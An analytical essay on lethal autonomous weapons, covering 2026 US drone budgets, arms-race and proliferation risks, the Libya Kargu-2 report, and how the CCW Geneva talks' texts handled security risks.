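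In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million that the office had received the year before.

Much of the money, however, is not for autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request, at a slightly lower figure of $53.6 billion, brought "all unmanned efforts" under one budget for the first time. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026) lists drone operator training, logistics and the defence of American bases among the request's purposes. The increase therefore reflects both growth and consolidation. Dawes's *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* (2021) reports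 that the United States budgeted $18 billion for autonomous weapons from 2016 to 2020, but comparing that figure with the new request would be misleading because the request also covers other spending.

Congress may also approve less than the amount requested. Part of the full $1.5 trillion defence request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that on 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and would probably end up closer to $1 trillion.

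The stated motives are better evidence of a race than the totals. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 to counter China with huge numbers of cheap drones. But this motive evidently did not ensure rapid progress. By 2025 Replicator was struggling because it lacked steady funding and a permanent home, and the new group absorbed it, according to an article in Defense One (2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies higher spending, including on drones, by pointing to the behaviour of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same passage also cites technological change, thin stocks of munitions and lessons from modern battlefields, which would be reasons to modernise even if rivals stopped buying drones.

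The same mixture appears in the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Its organisers want to produce cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and win "the cost exchange" by making an enemy spend more on defence than the attack cost. The target date for its initial operations is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Geneva talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*), so the command could be working before states finish drafting their instrument. But its start-up money depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

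These documents support half of the definition of an arms race, because American officials cite rivals as one reason to buy drones. The other half is that China or Russia is buying autonomous weapons mainly in response, which American budgets cannot show.

Reports of deployment also differ in how they categorise the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) includes the claim that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield, citing Ukraine. Le Poidevin instead describes "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. If a pilot picks out a truck and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, the software has not selected the target, so the drone may fall outside the Geneva characterisation. Both descriptions may be right about different drones. Both reports show that the software is in use, and that letting it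 choose the target instead of the pilot may require no new hardware.

### Stolen weapons and home-made ones

Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons by diversion, which means acquiring weapons that a state made or bought. Soldiers may sell them, militias may loot a depot, or a government may give them to a group it favours. The United Nations' *With Armed Robots, Drones, New Weapons on Horizon, States Must Fill Gaps* reports that Libya's delegate described such looting in a UN debate in October 2016. He said that people had opened the arsenals during his country's revolution and that the contents had spread inside and outside its borders. In the same debate, Venezuela warned that non-state actors could misuse robots once states had militarised them.

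A group could also build its own weapon from a commercial drone, an explosive and software that recognises people or vehicles. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, but people piloted those drones and chose the targets. To make an autonomous version, a group would need suitable software and a way to trigger the explosive, but it would not need weapons from a state arsenal.

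A treaty could do much more to prevent diversion than to stop armed groups from assembling their own weapons. It could limit production, forbid transfers to armed groups and oblige states to guard and record their stocks. In Geneva, states have at least acknowledged the danger, in a 2019 guiding principle on terrorist acquisition and a draft rule on transfers. But a treaty would hardly affect a workshop that uses farm drones and free software. Police work, controls on explosives, checks by sellers and defences against drones would matter more against such workshops, although a treaty could require states to criminalise such assembly.

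This distinction also helps answer the objection that terrorists ignore treaties. They do, but they depend on what others produce, so a treaty can still reduce the number of weapons they obtain. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, argues that once major powers manufacture the weapons in large numbers, some will reach the black market and then terrorists. If one in every thousand leaked, a world stock of a million would supply armed groups with a thousand weapons, and a stock of ten thousand would supply them with ten.

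The reply works only if the main producers join, and it does not apply to home-made weapons. The comparison with the Kalashnikov also has limits. A rifle still fires after decades in a shed, whereas a drone's batteries age and its maker could lock its software or set it to expire. But software, unlike a rifle, is easy to copy. If a state's targeting software leaked, armed groups could install it on commercial drones, so a theft from an arsenal would also help workshops that make their own weapons. A treaty that secured only the physical weapons would not prevent this.

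### A film and a passage about Libya

Campaigners used a side event on 13 November 2017, the first day of the GGE's first session, to show delegates the danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell screened "Slaughterbots", a film of nearly eight minutes produced by the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an executive on a stage presents tiny drones that use facial recognition and carry a small explosive charge. A plane drops $25 million worth of them, which he says is "enough to kill half a city", according to Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet*. Unknown attackers later use such drones against politicians and students. At the end, Russell warns that the technology already exists.

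The film illustrates why autonomy would matter to a small group, though it is fiction and provides no evidence of how likely such an attack is. A thousand piloted drones would normally need many trained pilots, while one person might launch a thousand autonomous ones. But the group would still have to obtain or build that many drones, and a state's factory could produce them much more easily than a workshop could. Without mass production or a large theft, the attack in the film would be much smaller.

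Many people believe the first real case came from Libya. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council (2021) on the previous year's fighting, in which forces affiliated with the UN-recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

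This shows what the panel believed about how the weapons were programmed, but not that a Kargu-2 selected a target on its own in any particular attack. The panel gave no date or place for such a strike and identified no one killed in one. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit the convoys, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is only an infographic. Dawes was therefore right to say only that autonomous weapons "may have killed" people for the first time.

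The panel was firmer about where the drones came from. It listed their transfer, which it identified on 27 May 2020, as a Turkish violation of the UN arms embargo. Libya is therefore a better example of proliferation than of autonomous killing. It is an imperfect example of proliferation to armed groups, because the recipients fought for a recognised government, even if militias were among them. The embargo also failed to stop the delivery, which gives less reason to expect that a new legal ban on transfers would be enough by itself.

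The recent reports do not show that armed groups have used autonomous weapons. When Stop Killer Robots argued in August 2026 that military AI was already causing harm, the users it named were both states, the United States in Iran and Israel in Gaza. Sudan could be more relevant, because the army there is fighting a powerful paramilitary force. But Le Poidevin does not say which side used the semi-autonomous weapons, or whether any of the weapons selected a target.

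## What the agreed texts say about these risks

Delegates and experts have raised all four risks in Geneva, but the texts that states have agreed there deal almost entirely with conduct in battle. This is mainly because the CCW works within international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

### Where humanitarian law stops

The UN Charter broadly limits a state's use of force to self-defence and action that the Security Council has authorised. IHL governs how the parties fight once a war has begun. Neither limits how many weapons a state may own. Arms control treaties can set such limits, but they bind only the states that join them.

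Lawyers deliberately keep the Charter's rules separate from IHL. If a soldier's duty to spare civilians depended on whose cause was just, each side would call the other the aggressor and consider itself free of that duty. IHL therefore binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

As a result, a weapon can fully comply with IHL and still start a war. Suppose that states A and B are at peace but expect trouble, and A's drones patrol the border with permission to attack any military radar that locks on to them. B switches on a new radar on a hill 20 kilometres from the nearest house. A drone detects the beam, identifies the radar correctly and destroys it, killing two uniformed technicians. B's generals, who can no longer see that stretch of the border, assume that A's aircraft are on their way and attack first.

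The radar was a military target, and the strike endangered no civilians. IHL requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but this is usually read to mean harm from the attack itself, not from the war the enemy may start in reply. Most of IHL did not apply until the strike, because A and B were not yet in an armed conflict. B would have to base its complaint on the Charter, and A could reply that nobody in its government had ordered the strike.

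IHL does impose one relevant duty in peacetime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing A's drone would ask whether it can distinguish a military radar from a civilian one, but they would not have to consider whether B will buy similar drones next year or how B will interpret the first shot.

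### From the 2016 list to the rolling text

After the third informal meeting, in 2016, the chair listed the risk of an arms race among the subjects for the future GGE. Under one of the eleven guiding principles of 2019, a state that develops or buys autonomous weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring them, but it may still go ahead. The GGE's 2023 conclusions, which Digital Watch summarises, had a narrower focus on control over the weapon itself, including limits on its targets and on the duration and scope of its operation.

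The rolling text of 18 December 2025, in which the GGE on LAWS recorded its provisional agreement, does not mention an arms race, escalation, proliferation or the threshold for war. The closest it comes is a line saying that states should make "unintended engagements" less likely through understandable controls, guidance and training. But an engagement is a single attack. In the flash war on the river, only the first shot would clearly count as unintended, because every later shot would come from a system that returned fire as its designers intended.

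Only 17 days earlier, states in New York had listed all four risks in the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). They expressed concern about an emerging arms race, miscalculation, "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", and proliferation to non-state actors. They also affirmed that the UN Charter applies to autonomous weapons.

The two texts differ more in wording than in practical effect. The Assembly named the risks in the preamble, where it gives its reasons, and attached no measure to any of them. In the numbered paragraphs, it encouraged further exchanges on security, among other subjects, and called on the CCW's members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". That left most of the work to the CCW, which concentrates on IHL.

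Much of the contrast comes from the voting rules. In New York a majority can adopt a text, as it did with the committee's resolution of October 2026, while in Geneva any one state can have a line removed. The CCW's aims are broader than its practice suggests. In its preamble, the states that drafted it in 1980 expressed a wish to help end the arms race. A delegate who raises the arms race can therefore cite the treaty's stated aims, although none of the protocols builds on that aim.

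### Limits that would also slow an exchange of fire

Several provisions of the December text would nevertheless reduce security risks if states followed them. They set out measures that states "should" take to keep the weapons under human judgement and control, so that the weapons comply with the law.

One measure is to limit how many engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously, but the text does not specify a number. In the river scenario, a cap of three ended the exchange of fire within seconds. If A's commander expects to meet 200 tanks in an empty valley, however, a cap of 200 could satisfy the provision. That cap would not have interrupted the river exchange, which reached 150 shots a side.

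The same provision covers duration and area. Limiting a patrol to one hour would do little about an exchange that is over in minutes, though it would reduce the time in which rival systems could meet. A limit on area would help more. If A's drones had to stay five kilometres from the river, a stray drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would take three minutes to reach it, and an officer might notice in that time. However, a commander who thinks only about civilians would be most willing to let drones roam in an empty border strip, where they are most likely to meet B's.

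States should also ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that switches itself off after an hour would apparently comply even if nobody could recall it. That would protect a farmer who walks into the area the next morning, but a flash war would be over well within the hour. A mechanism that disarmed the drone as soon as it crossed a boundary would help much more against a flash war.

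A further measure would prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would make the weapon easier to predict, at least for its owner. But on the last day of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the corresponding paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection would keep a flash war going, since each system would shoot because it was under fire.

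Sri Lanka noticed a similar problem in the draft of 3 September, where the words "as feasible" had appeared in a paragraph on human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate warned that armies could treat supervision as unfeasible "in highly intensified military operations". Machines would exchange fire fastest in those operations.

The text also prohibits using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. This prohibition probably doesn't cover every autonomous weapon likely to meet a rival's, though an opponent of such weapons might argue that it does because no one can foresee what the two will do together. It applies only to effects that users must anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", so the limits of the radar case apply here too.

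The ICRC wanted the Group to restrict targets further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects whose use can change, such as a bus that carries troops in the morning and may carry civilians by the afternoon. The rule would protect civilians but do little to prevent escalation, because missiles and radars are the losses most likely to make a government fear a first strike.

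The ICRC's other proposal, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, would do more for security. The ICRC wanted it partly because of the risk of proliferation and of criminal or terrorist use. If states built no such weapons, armed groups could not steal them from arsenals, though they could still build their own in workshops. The July draft did not include the prohibition.

None of these measures would make it harder for a government to decide on war, and they could even make it easier. A's cabinet might be more willing to send a drone across the river if the drone has a boundary, a timer and a cap than if it could attack anything it met.

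### The rule on acquiring and transferring weapons

The December text contained one rule on possession, under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. States could keep the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those weapons once they no longer needed them.

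This was the closest the Group came to arms control, but the rule covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A could build a hundred thousand drones that reliably distinguish tanks from tractors without breaking the rule, however B reacted. A could also sell them to a government that hands weapons to militias, because the rule depended on what a weapon can do, not who receives it. Even the face-recognising drones in the campaigners' film might have been allowed, since a commander could release them over a battlefield without civilians. The rule would mainly have kept crude, indiscriminate systems out of arsenals and off the market, which would still help, because armed groups could misuse those too.

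By September 2026, the rule appeared as paragraph 34 of the draft report. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia accepted it early in the final week on the basis that later negotiations would settle the exceptions. Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was equivalent to the "never under any circumstances" obligations in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Its delegate said that if it was not, the Group was creating a different standard and would have to consider that standard's limits.

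On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning session. He added that the paragraph might return in negotiations on an instrument.

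His dilemma was real, although New Zealand thought the Group could have kept the main substance of the paragraph in a less prescriptive form. Cuba said a majority had supported the paragraph. Austria, Brazil, Chile and the Philippines were also unhappy with the deletion. Germany "deeply" regretted it and said for the record that it still considered manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer an integral part of future negotiations. None of these states blocked the report over the deletion.

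Armenia and India raised the issue of diversion, which the deleted paragraph had not directly addressed. Armenia wanted the text to cover the risks of transferring such systems, including the risk that they end up with someone other than the intended recipient. India said nobody had objected to working on diversion but acknowledged that little time remained. The following week, In den Bosch's overview of the adopted elements included neither transfer nor diversion.

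The Group made further cuts before it adopted the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Earlier versions had referred to international law as a whole, but the final one refers only to IHL. In the December text, human control was meant to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which is broad enough to include the Charter's rules on the use of force. In den Bosch later used a slightly broader phrase than IHL, "international law applicable in armed conflict", but this too seems to assume that a conflict is under way.

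Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development, the stages at which a state in an arms race would be tempted to take less care. It also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Predictability, reliability and traceability were still in the draft of 3 September, so they were removed in the last day and a half. Losing predictability is probably the most harmful to security, because an officer trying to prevent an accidental exchange has to know how the weapon will react. In den Bosch described a weaker requirement that remains, which is that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

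### The dispute over the forum

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Russia objected to new rules at the September preparatory meeting, arguing that existing law suffices and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Even if both points are right, they address only the humanitarian concern. A drone that spares civilians better than artillery does could still destroy B's radar, and B would still want drones to match A's.

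Russia's delegate also called the CCW the best possible platform, said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions. These positions suit a government that wants to block new restrictions.

Other states defended the forum for different reasons. South Africa saw rising military spending and geopolitical tensions as reasons to negotiate there, while Britain valued it for grounding the discussions in international humanitarian law.

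The argument for a narrow focus is that governments can agree on IHL because they have already accepted most of it, and restating it does not require any army to give up a weapon. The evidence for this is fairly good. Russia and Ukraine took part in the final week, as did India and Pakistan, and none of them blocked the report. The same four seem unlikely to agree on limits to how many drones each may own.

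However, the agreement was easier to reach because it demanded little of states. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. If that is right, a state that feared its rival's drones before September 2026 still has as much reason to fear them. The ICRC had asked for additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

Broadening the talks to cover security fully would also help the other side of the argument, because some delegates would argue that their countries need autonomous weapons against dangerous neighbours. Austria used "security" to mean the danger that autonomous weapons pose to peace. But India, which said that states "inhabit different security realities", and Japan, which asked for a balance between humanitarian and security considerations, were probably thinking at least partly of military needs.

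States could instead negotiate outside the Geneva talks, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect an arms race among those three, but it could do more to limit proliferation if medium-sized exporters joined, since armed groups can also get drones from those exporters.

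The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice, which might help with security without going beyond IHL. Its delegate described them partly as a "confidence building and transparency measure". In the stag hunt, such reassurance could help both sides hold back. But B mostly needs to know what A's drones will do when a radar locks on to them, and B would not learn that from information about legal reviews. Türkiye said that it did not read the report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

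Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had separately announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.
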